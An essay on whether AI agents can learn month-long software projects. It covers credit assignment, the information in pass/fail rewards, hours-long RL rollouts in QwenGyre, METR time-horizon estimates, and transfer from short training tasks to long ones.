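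A project doesn't fit these assumptions well. The bound still depends on the number of states, and the state of a software project includes every file and everything the agent has found out. An agent will visit only a tiny fraction of these states and rarely see the same one twice. The result doesn't cover the hidden combination lock either, because the learner there can't tell which state it is in. The bound also limits the number of attempts, not the time they take, so an attempt with 10,000 steps still takes about 100 times as long as one with 100.

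Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether a learner needs a score for every step or only one at the end. They start with trajectories that have only final scores. The learner fits a model that assigns a reward to each step so that the rewards in a trajectory add up to its final score, and then uses these rewards as if someone had supplied them.

The obvious worry is that errors will cancel. The fitted model might give a database design 0.3 too much and the later testing 0.3 too little, and the total would still be right. But suppose other projects reach the same midpoint with a different design and then go through the same testing. Their totals will come out wrong unless the model makes the same error about their designs, so fitting the totals corrects the mistake. For N trajectories of H steps, the error in judging a new policy is at most of the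 order of

H^(3/2) × √( C log(M/δ) / N )

M is the number of candidate reward models, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the policy that collected the data did so. To keep the error fixed, N has to grow with H³. Ten times as many steps could therefore require a thousand times as many trajectories, but this growth is far slower than exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that if step-by-step scores work better in practice, the likely cause is the training algorithms, not a basic lack of information in final scores.

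The proof assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, that the data cover what a good policy would do, and that one of the candidate reward models is correct. The second assumption is hard to meet for a language model whose state is the full text of everything it has done, because two different routes never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage here means coverage of whole trajectories, and that the ratio can grow exponentially with length.

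An agent that works from the project's files and a short summary might come closer to revisiting the same state, because different routes could lead to nearly the same program and the same notes. But if the notes leave out why the agent rejected a design, the state no longer contains everything relevant.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that collect their own data as they learn. With good coverage, the number of attempts needed again grows with at most about the cube of the task's length. The paper also constructed two-step tasks in which a learner that sees only the total reward needs exponentially many attempts, while one that sees a reward after each step needs a number that grows with the square of the number of parameters in the reward. Length is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to make credit assignment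 exponentially hard. The difficulty depends more on whether the same situations come up often enough, in different combinations, for a learner to separate their effects.

Jia and colleagues also prove that developers can make valid step scores by running continuations from saved points, as long as they reward each action for how much it changes the chance of success. Rewarding the chance of success itself can produce a worse policy. Developers therefore have a sound way to learn from outcomes in software projects, if they can run enough continuations.

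### What a recording would add

A recorded project lets a model learn from a decision without measuring that decision's effect on the outcome. In the earlier example, it took about 300 rollouts to see that one database design was better by ten percentage points. Suppose experts choose the better design four times out of five. About 11 recordings of that choice would be enough to distinguish their preference from a coin toss with the same confidence, and a model could imitate it.

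This would be a large saving, but only if the experts choose well and the same choice comes up repeatedly in the recordings. Equal credit works worst for decisions that come up once per project, which also have the fewest examples in a collection of recordings.

A recording of a successful project doesn't mark which steps mattered, so a model that imitates it learns the expert's detours too. The recording does contain some evidence of which steps mattered. If a team drops a design in week two, it shows that the work on that design didn't end up in the product, and perhaps why. But the work may have been worth doing if it ruled out a bad approach, and plenty of work that stays in a product makes no difference to its success.

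Developers could delete steps from a recorded software project and replay it, as TrajEvolve does, but they could do the same with an agent's own successful runs. An expert could also read through an agent's finished rollout and mark the few decisions that determined the result, which might take a day instead of six weeks. Knowing how the project ended would make this easier, but it would also tempt the expert to blame whatever happened just before things went wrong.

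## The information and time that long rollouts require

Even a perfect method of credit assignment could use only the final score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that score contains far too little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he calculated that reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model about a millionth as much information as pretraining does for the same amount of computation. Long rollouts also take time, and more money doesn't always make them faster. Both problems make it doubtful that developers can run enough of them.

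### Bits per rollout

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In pretraining, a model learns something from every token. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so identifying one takes about 16 bits. But the preceding text usually makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits for most of pretraining.

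A pass/fail score gives the model at most one bit of information, however long the rollout was. Ord considered OpenAI's o3, which succeeded at half of METR's tasks that take people about an hour and a half, and guessed that it generated around a million tokens on each. Three bits per token is three million times as much as one bit per million tokens, and the ratio grows with the length of the task.

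One bit is also the best case. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a surprising result is more informative than an expected one. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the average over successes and failures is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The slope of H is log₂((1 − p)/p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it. H therefore peaks at a success rate of 50%, where it equals 1 bit. At a success rate of 1%, a success provides 6.64 bits and a failure provides 0.0145 bits, so the average per rollout is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

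| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 64 | 0.12 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |

In the earlier example of a six-week project, an agent that succeeds at half of its one-week tasks completes the whole project one time in 64. The formula is symmetrical, so a success rate of 99% yields only 0.08 bits, the same as a rate of 1%. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who want to make an already competent agent very reliable.

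Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has used the same formula to compare reinforcement learning with imitation. If a policy gives the right answer a probability of p, showing it that answer conveys log₂(1/p) bits. A model that would pick the right database design once in a thousand attempts learns about 10 bits from being shown that design, but only about 0.01 bits on average from each of its own attempts. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of computation. A model that starts at one success in 100,000 would therefore spend most of its training at success rates so low that pass/fail scores provide almost no information. He thinks this also helps explain why self-play worked so well, since an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 50%.

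### What the bit count leaves out

Ord quotes Newman's remark about one bit of learning per month, but he also gives reasons not to rely too heavily on his own calculation. It gives the maximum a model could learn, and a model may learn much less than the maximum in pretraining too. Developers can also give partial scores. A 32-bit score could in principle carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. Bits also differ in usefulness, since it almost always helps to know whether a task succeeded and rarely helps to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

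A bit of information from reinforcement learning seems to be far more useful than a bit from pretraining. DeepSeek's R1-Zero received marks for about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning, so it learned at most 5.3 million bits about which were correct. Its pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens had supplied up to 44 trillion bits, at 3 bits per token. Reinforcement learning therefore produced large gains in mathematics from about an eight-millionth as much information as pretraining.

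Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, at first agreed with Ord's reasoning and was puzzled by results like this. He explains them in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) by arguing that most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any particular task and obscures the useful part. A pass/fail score contains very little information, but all of it is about the task. He says reinforcement learning can often take a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in hundreds or thousands of updates, and that strong gains sometimes appear within ten.

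Millidge's main evidence is that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. But the model wrote those attempts itself, so their tokens contain little that it didn't already know. The only substantial new information is which attempts succeeded, and reinforcement learning uses that too. A human expert's record contains choices the model would not have made, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of recordings.

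By Ord's estimate, a recorded project of a million tokens could carry up to 3 million bits. Most of them would be about things like variable names and the order in which someone opened files. In the earlier example of a project with 40 major decisions, each of which the model gets right half the time, the expert's choices would account for only 40 of these bits. That is still far more than the model would learn from its own attempts, because only about one in a trillion would succeed.

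The calculation also counts only the information in the score. During a rollout, an agent reads error messages, test results and documents, and it could learn from those whether or not it succeeds. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur, who learns very little from whether her last company succeeded and a great deal from what happened along the way. GRPO uses this information only where the agent's own actions depend on it. DreamerV3, the agent that found diamonds in Minecraft, used it by learning to predict what would follow each action. A language agent that learned to predict the results of its own commands could likewise get far more than one bit from a failed project.

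### Human time and clock time

An agent could do Newman's month of work in less than a month. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month, and an agent ten times faster would need about 17 hours. Since a year has 8,760 hours, a developer could run about 500 consecutive rounds of projects that would each take a person a month, with each round using a policy that had learned from the previous one.

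If a project has to wait a month for an experiment or a customer, a faster agent doesn't shorten the wait, and the developer gets about 12 rounds a year. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 updates. At one update per round, that many would take about 20 years with 17-hour rounds and almost 870 years with month-long ones.

Many projects can run in parallel, though. A company that ran 1,000 month-long projects at a time would have 12,000 scores after a year. By the arithmetic in the previous section, that is plenty to detect a decision that changes the chance of success by ten percentage points. But parallel projects can't build on one another. If an agent must get past one obstacle before it can discover the next, a thousand copies may all stop at the same obstacle, and the developer has to wait for the next round to see what comes after it. A large seed company could run a thousand crop trials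 at once, but few companies could find a thousand clients willing to let an untrained agent manage their projects.

Developers can update the model more often by starting new rollouts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from attempts by an older version of itself. Millidge says that language models tolerate this much less well than older game-playing programs did, and that even tiny numerical differences between the model that generates the rollouts and the one being trained can make training collapse.

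Recordings have an advantage because a company can record a thousand month-long projects in the same month, and none of them depends on how good its current model is. This saves no time when an agent can finish a month's programming overnight, but it could save years in work that has to wait for natural processes or other people.

### A training run with hours-long rollouts

Developers already train on rollouts that take hours. *QWENGYRE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) describes how Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, on rollouts of about 700,000 tokens. The tasks resembled those in NL2RepoBench, which tests whether an agent can build a complete software project from a written specification.

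In one logged rollout, for example, the task was to build a Python toolkit with nine packages. The agent made 636 calls to the model and handed parts of the work to sub-agents, one of which was interrupted. At one point the agent's own tests passed, but a further check showed that several packages were missing, so it started another attempt at the missing work. It also replaced its history with a summary when the text grew too long. Such a rollout branches into several histories, and the system trains on up to five of them, weighting the result so that a rollout with many branches doesn't count more than one with few.

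Each update used 32 tasks with 16 rollouts per task. A second model scored the resulting software with independently written tests. When an agent ran out of time, the system scored whatever it had finished, so a nearly complete program could earn more than an empty folder. The system discarded a rollout if it couldn't get a valid score before a separate, overall deadline.

Waiting was a serious problem because training on a task can't begin until all 16 of its rollouts have scores, and the slowest often took much longer than the rest. For 61.1% of the tasks with complete timing records, the slowest rollout took at least four hours. To reduce the waiting, QwenGyre moved groups of processors from generating rollouts to training as they became free, then back. It completed 48 updates in 75.4 hours this way, compared with 91.5 hours when all the processors switched together and 134.6 hours when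 each had a fixed job. Updates came about every 1.6 hours, even though many rollouts took longer than that, because the system launched the rollouts for several updates at once.

Over those 48 updates, the model's score on NL2RepoBench rose from 52.5% to 58.5%. Each update used 32 × 16 rollouts, so the run took about 24,600 rollouts and 17 billion tokens. If each rollout had been scored only as a pass or fail, the scores would have supplied at most about 24,600 bits of information. Partial scores supplied more, but still very little compared with pretraining.

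The result is good evidence that outcome scores can improve an agent whose attempts take hours. It doesn't show that an agent could learn such tasks from scratch, since the model already scored 52.5% at the start, and Wang and colleagues don't report how much it had learned from demonstrations before then.

The paper also does not report how long people would need for the tasks. If the agent worked ten times faster than a person, a four-hour rollout would correspond to about a week of human work, and a rollout covering a month of work would take roughly four times as long. Forty-eight updates might then take two weeks instead of three days, which a large company could easily wait for. The run used 192 server nodes, so the longer version would be expensive, but probably not prohibitively so.

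Besides being shorter than a month-long project, these tasks gave the agent a full specification at the start, which nobody changed along the way, and had tests that could assess unfinished work. A project in which the customer rejects the first version after two weeks has none of these features. Time limits are another problem. In 38.2% of the tasks that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the slowest rollout ended at the overall deadline, even though they had extended the time limit for this model. Unless developers extend the limits again, training on longer projects could mean discarding many of the attempts that take longest.

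### Effective horizon length

Concern about the cost of long tasks is older than reasoning models. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a long draft report estimating when it would be affordable to train an AI that could transform the economy. Her estimate of the training cost was roughly

computation per second of experience × effective horizon length × number of samples

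The effective horizon length is how much experience a model must process, on average, before it is possible to tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For predicting text, it can be very short, because the next token immediately shows whether the prediction was good. If the only evidence is the result of a month-long project, the horizon could be 167 hours. With everything else equal, training would then cost about 10,000 times as much as with a one-minute horizon.

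Cotra was very uncertain about the right value. She considered three ranges: one second to about 17 minutes, about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and about 12 days to about 32 years. The choice of range greatly changed her forecasts.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A novel takes a year to write, but a model learns much about writing novels by predicting one word at a time. Partial scores and value functions can also shorten the horizon, and short tasks can too if the skills they teach carry over to long ones.

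The formula is least accurate for current agents if it applies one horizon to all of training. Cotra expected larger models to need more samples, and a model that had to learn everything from month-long projects would need an impossible number. Qwen 3.8 had already learned nearly everything it knew, much of it with a horizon of one token, before it improved with about 24,600 long rollouts. The long horizon multiplied the compute for only that last stage. Cotra moved partly towards this view in 2022, when she gave more weight to short horizons.

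Her assumption could still hold for skills that appear only in long projects. If an agent learns nothing before the last stage about when to abandon a month's work, it will have to learn this entirely from month-long samples.

### Why longer tasks haven't slowed progress

If long rollouts are inefficient, AI progress should have slowed as tasks got longer. Patel asked about this in *Questions about the Future of AI*, when the tasks in question took an agent two hours. In 2026 he offered prize money for an explanation of why the slowdown hadn't happened. *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* gives two reasons to have expected one: an agent may need to do days of work before anyone can score it, and developers had already increased the computation for reinforcement learning so much that they couldn't repeat the increase. Readers' comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggest that the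 three winning essays all answered other questions, but that several people wrote about this one.

Some forecasters expected a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that the length of tasks that agents could complete was growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to the older rate of about threefold in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. The doubling time of roughly 3.6 months that Faisal reported in late 2026 still amounts to about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though it may still come.

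In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke suggests that people may be bad at noticing a slowdown, because they can easily see when a model is less capable than they are but find it much harder to judge one that is more capable. This may be true of impressions, but it doesn't explain why measured task lengths have kept growing.

Goedecke's other suggestions are better. Training software contains mistakes so serious that fixing one could more than offset the extra resources that longer tasks require. For example, an early training run for GPT-4 reportedly used a number format too imprecise to add up many small numbers accurately. Goedecke also argues that agents have improved partly through traits such as persistence. In one well-known experiment, models failed long versions of a puzzle because they did not attempt solutions that required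 hundreds of moves, although they could write a program to solve it. Agents might learn persistence from a few bits of information, since the same habit matters in every rollout.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* gives most of the credit to better pretraining, along with better data and better product design, as in Claude Code. It argues that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities learned in pretraining, and that major improvements in Claude and Gemini came with new pretrained models. Better pretraining can't be the full explanation, because R1-Zero improved greatly with no change to its pretrained model. But the argument fits the evidence that reinforcement learning works best when a model already has the component skills, and better pretraining would also raise the rollouts' initial success rate.

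The cost of each rollout has also been falling. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, examines a further argument from Ord. He holds that reinforcement learning mostly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. He also estimated that developers need 10,000 times more computation for reinforcement learning to match what a model gains from 100 times more computation when answering. His main evidence was a pair of OpenAI charts, in which a model's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computation when answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning.

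Epoch AI agrees that longer outputs account for much of the benefit, but it doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis. In another study, a better training algorithm than GRPO more than doubled the rate of improvement. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. In April 2025, one model used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and that December another model used 5 million to reach about the same score.

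This could largely answer Patel. If, each year, the tasks at the limit of agents' ability get ten times longer and the cost of a task of fixed length falls five- to tenfold, a rollout at the limit costs at most twice as much as it did the year before. The estimate is crude because some of the savings come from smaller models that learn by imitating larger ones, and a developer training the largest model doesn't get those savings. Lower costs also don't shorten a month-long wait for an experiment.

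Patel put the question to Millidge, John Schulman and Charlie O'Neill in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation he published in September 2026. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the conversation, Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which developers train the model on large amounts of material that resembles the work they want it to do. Millidge said that synthetic examples of reasoning, written by models, already bring a model about 80% of the way to its final performance. O'Neill added that a model's success rate on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, and that many such jumps at different times look like steady progress. He also thought that skill gained on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones.

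Mid-training is the explanation that matters most for recorded projects. In his essay, Millidge says that ordinary internet text contains too few examples of agents at work, and that mid-training has to raise the success rate before reinforcement learning can do much. He says the industry currently approaches exploration by either collecting human data on every valuable kind of task or showing models enough examples of people exploring that they learn to do it themselves.

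Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Millidge's view that progress on benchmarks reflects the billions of dollars companies have paid doctors, scientists and other experts for questions, answers and examples of their reasoning. Millidge took the need for so much human effort as a reason to expect slower progress. Patel has since come to expect faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that AI's progress in fields with checkable results had helped persuade him to expect superintelligence by 2030.

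The pace of progress shows that Ord's millionfold ratio is a poor guide to how fast agents improve. But the companies were buying demonstrations throughout, so it doesn't show that agents improved without them. The demonstrations Millidge describes are questions with example answers and reasoning, not recordings of projects that took weeks. If agents can now do a week's work after training mainly on shorter examples, the useful comparison is between the lengths of the tasks they practised on and the tasks they can do.

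## Generalisation from short training tasks to long projects

Researchers can make this comparison in controlled experiments, because they know exactly which tasks a model was trained on. If skill carries over from short tasks to long ones, developers need neither recorded projects nor rollouts that last for weeks.

### The same task with more steps

Long tasks usually involve harder decisions as well as more of them, so it is difficult to tell which makes an agent fail. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using tasks that have the same decision rules and need the same kind of reasoning, and differ only in the number of actions required. A toy example would be a robot that has to fetch either 3 boxes or 30 from the same warehouse.

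Increasing the number of actions alone made training severely unstable, which Kim and colleagues attribute to problems with exploration and credit assignment. Reducing the horizon stabilised training, and the agents ended up better at long tasks. Models trained this way also did better on versions of the task longer than those they had practised on.

This is encouraging for the rollout side because it suggests that short tasks can be the better training even when the real work is long. But the experiment's design excludes any skill that only long tasks require. A robot that can fetch 3 boxes already has all the skills it needs to fetch 30, and the dispute is about whether a six-week project also requires only skills that short tasks can teach.

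Training attempts can also be too short to teach the right habits. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) trained agents on simulated websites with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 steps per attempt. Agents limited to five steps learned quickly but got worse as training continued. Agents with longer limits learned more slowly and less steadily, but did better on a content management site, where an agent has to look around before it acts. The limit made little difference on a simpler discussion site. To address this, the paper lengthens the attempts as training goes on.

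*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that some policies for reaching a given goal can reach distant goals after learning only from nearby ones. The proof relies on the fact that an optimal policy sets out for a distant goal in the same way as for a waypoint on the shortest route there. For example, if York lies on the shortest route from London to Edinburgh, a driver should leave London the same way for either city. Someone who knows the best way to every nearby town can therefore make the whole trip, provided they know that York is on the way. In a project, finding out which intermediate goals are on the way is often a large part of the work.

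### Chained problems

Besides its theory of practising on shorter tasks, *h1* reports experiments with long problems made by linking short ones from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. Each answer becomes a number in the next question. In one chain, a babysitter earns $10. A girl then wants a wallet costing ten times that amount, and after counting her savings and gifts she is $5 short. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that a man writes to each of two friends twice a week, and the last question asks how many pages he writes in a year. The model earns a reward only for the last answer, 1,040.

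The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 steps on chains of two problems, and so on up to chains of five. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems and 35.1% of chains of two. If solving a chain required only solving each problem in it, the model would have solved 0.828², or 68.5%, of the chains of two.

| Problems in the chain | Expected from skill on single problems | Before training | After training on chains up to one problem shorter | After training on chains this long |
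|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.5% | 35.1% | 39.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 20.1% | – | 37.8% |
| 4 | 47.0% | 6.7% | 15.6% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 9.8% |

*h1* explains the gap between the second and third columns by splitting each step into two abilities:

sⱼ = p × σⱼ × sⱼ₋₁

Here sⱼ is the probability that everything is still correct after problem j, and p is the probability of solving a problem on its own. σⱼ is the probability of handling what the chain adds there, such as retaining an earlier result and putting it in the right place. For chains of two, 35.1% is about half of 68.5%, so the model handled the link correctly only about half the time. Some of these failures may be an artefact of the method, because inserting a computed number into a question can produce oddities such as a letter of 37.5 pages, which might cause a small model to make errors even without a chain.

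Practice on single problems added only about 4 points on chains of two, compared with 21 from practice on chains of two themselves. But once the model had practised on linked problems, much of the skill carried over to slightly longer chains. Practice on chains of up to three problems produced nearly three-quarters of the eventual gain on chains of four, and practice on chains of up to four produced nine-tenths of the gain on chains of five. So once an agent has practised on some linked tasks, it may need fairly little extra training to handle slightly longer ones.

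The order of training mattered. Models that practised only on chains of five, or on a random mixture of lengths, didn't improve on the longer chains, even when the mixture used as much computation as the staged training. The model trained in stages also improved on much harder material, including competition problems, where its accuracy rose by up to a factor of 2.06. These problems take several steps to solve, but nobody has counted the steps, so we can't tell from this result how much extra length the model learned to handle. *R-Horizon* (2025) also linked existing problems for reinforcement learning, and found that the training taught models to divide their thinking better among the linked problems.

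Transfer to longer chains has been measured only from three problems to four and from four to five, and even the best model solved fewer than one in ten chains of five. Each step made the task 25% to 33% longer. Going from one-week projects to six-week projects would take seven or eight steps of that size.

### When transfer fails

An experiment with larger increases in task length had worse results. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate correct actions in four-step tasks, until it completed all of them. The model then completed 25% of eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step ones.

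The model evidently got worse at individual decisions once it was further into a task than it had ever been in training, rather than just accumulating small errors. Even when the researchers filled in all the earlier actions correctly, it chose the right next action beyond the fourth step only 68.8% of the time in eight-step tasks and 50.4% of the time in 16-step tasks. At 68.8% per step, it would complete four more steps 22% of the time, which is close to the observed 25%.

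The model was able to learn the longer tasks when it was trained on them directly. The paper cautions that its longer tasks also gave the agent more and larger files to keep track of, so length may not be the only cause. The model learned by imitation, while the agents in *h1* learned from their own attempts at gradually longer problems. Imitating short demonstrations seems to be a poor way to prepare an agent for long work, so a large stock of short recordings may not replace a few long ones.

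An agent's ability to decide when to stop also depends on the length of its training tasks. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained on trajectories of different lengths, labelled from 4K to 16K. Those trained on the shortest gave up too early, while those trained on the longest were best at recovering from mistakes but kept changing code that already worked. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13 rounds on average, while the 16K agent succeeded in three and took 23. In some failures on another task, the 16K agent wrote a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a small formatting problem.

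Eight attempts are too few to rank the agents on any one task. Still, the pattern suggests that agents pick up a sense of how long work should take from the tasks they practise on. An agent trained on one-day tasks might submit a six-week project on the second day.

### What METR's time horizons measure

Leading companies' agents are far more capable than the small models in these experiments. METR estimates their time horizons by running each agent six times on every task in its collection, and by paying skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The curve can be written as

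P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls. At t = h, the formula gives 50%. Suppose h is 40 hours and β is 1. The agent would then succeed at one in seven projects of 240 hours, or six working weeks, compared with one in 64 in the earlier example of independent weeks. The smaller penalty for length assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the tasks that METR has tested.

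An agent with a 40-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of success on 40-hour tasks overall, but its chance on each task can be much higher or lower. A GPT-5 agent, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks that an agent always fails matter most for training, because they provide no success to learn from.

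Agents have repeatedly become too capable for the tests to measure well. Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said in February that agents had nearly outgrown an enlarged collection too. In May, METR warned that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues' report on the update says in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

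The best current estimate is Faisal's, a horizon of about one working week with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The doubling time is the more trustworthy of the two numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-analysed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

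If very long tasks required a skill that agents lacked, progress should stall at some task length. Fithian found that, apart from an easy stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI rises almost steadily with each doubling of the time a human needs. His 228 tasks therefore showed no sign of a length at which progress stalls, though few of them were very long.

### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report introduced the effective horizon length, now works at METR. In January 2026 she forecast the length of software task that the best agents could complete half the time by the end of 2026. At the time, the figure for the leading model was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40.

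Cotra gave up this forecast in early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had come out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 tasks in METR's collection estimated to take humans more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was a horizon of over 100 hours.

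The November figure of about 40 hours was well above her first median but less than half her second guess. Both comparisons are rough, because METR changed its tasks in between and her second guess was for tasks like those in the old collection.

Cotra was also impressed by a few much larger projects. Agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a large game to a new platform. Each would have taken a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but she thought they meant that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. These are probably the best public examples of agents completing projects as long as the ones in this dispute, but they are unusually favourable cases. A compiler has to follow a detailed published standard, and an agent can check its work against existing compilers.

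### Clean tasks and ordinary work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. It compares agents with people who are new to the work, like a freelancer in the first week of a contract, not with employees who know the program and its history. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score much lower when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

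The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's researchers scored the tests and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task is necessarily long, so the failures suggest that unclear goals and slow feedback are a separate obstacle from length. In practice the two obstacles tend to occur together, because nobody can fully specify a six-month research project on the first day.

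Figures from inside the companies support the same conclusion. Naam estimates that the best models on September 1 had a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company, which is therefore about 12 minutes. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in the same month that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

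These claims are compatible, because an agent can complete some three-day tasks that a researcher has defined carefully and still fail more than one time in five on short requests that leave half the requirements unstated. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. So agents have learned to do long tasks that somebody else has specified, which is only part of carrying out a project.

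### What the agents practised on

The leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how an agent learned to do a week's work. It may have practised only on one-day tasks and transferred that skill to longer ones. It may instead have practised on tasks that take people a week, in which case its ability shows no transfer. QwenGyre's four-hour rollouts, for example, could each cover work that would take a person about a week. Or the company may have secretly paid experts to record themselves working for weeks.

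The timing makes this last possibility less likely to be the full explanation. Horizons rose from about five hours to about 12 in the two and a half months between two Claude models, and a large collection of recorded projects would take months to make. Meta only announced its logging programme in April 2026, after both models had come out. Such recordings are also unlikely to have driven the trend since 2019, when agents could do only very short tasks.

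A company could settle much of this by publishing the length of the longest tasks in each model's training data and of the longest tasks the model can complete, both in hours of human work. If the second figure were much larger than the first, that would be strong evidence of transfer. The company would also need to say whether any training examples were cut from longer tasks. *KLong* describes an agent for extremely long tasks that was first trained to imitate long trajectories. Its developers cut these into pieces because a whole trajectory would not fit into the model's input. Someone who looked only at the length of the pieces would wrongly conclude that the agent had never seen long work.

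### Do very long projects need new skills?

Cotra offers the best argument that training on short tasks can generalise to long projects. She argues that human work seems to become easier to divide as it gets longer. A one-hour task, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is nearly impossible to share out because each action depends on everything before it. An eight-hour task divides a little more easily. For a month-long task, a team can benefit from writing a design document and working on the parts in parallel, and projects that take years of work almost always consist of smaller milestones. She suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each.

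If every long project could be split into shorter tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and all of them would keep notes so that no single agent had to understand the whole project. Agents are cheap to run and don't get tired, so they could write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate.

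The argument depends on catching bad parts early. A six-month project is about 1,000 hours of work, or roughly twelve parts of 80 hours. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of such parts. If nobody checks them, the chance that all twelve are right is one in 4,096. If a reliable test follows each part and the agent tries again after every failure, it needs about 24 attempts in total, which is feasible. Dividing a project therefore helps most when each part has its own test, and much less when faults appear only after the parts are joined.

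Software outside the model can take over some of the coordination. In their survey of long tasks, Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent on track depends increasingly on the program that runs it, which coordinates the work and recovers from errors, more than on the reliability of the model itself. They add that the two contributions are hard to separate, and that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer. If they are right about the trend, developers can write part of what a project manager knows into ordinary code, and the model doesn't have to learn that part from human examples.

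Cotra thinks the extreme version probably won't work. Even teams that formally track every task benefit greatly when everyone has a sense of the larger aim. It might take two months just to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that sense to carry it out. One could try to divide the planning too. If planning always takes a third as long as the work, the two-month plan would take about three weeks to plan, and those three weeks would take about one week to plan. But deciding how the parts fit together may be the hardest part of the project to divide, because it is the work that most needs a single planner to understand the whole project.

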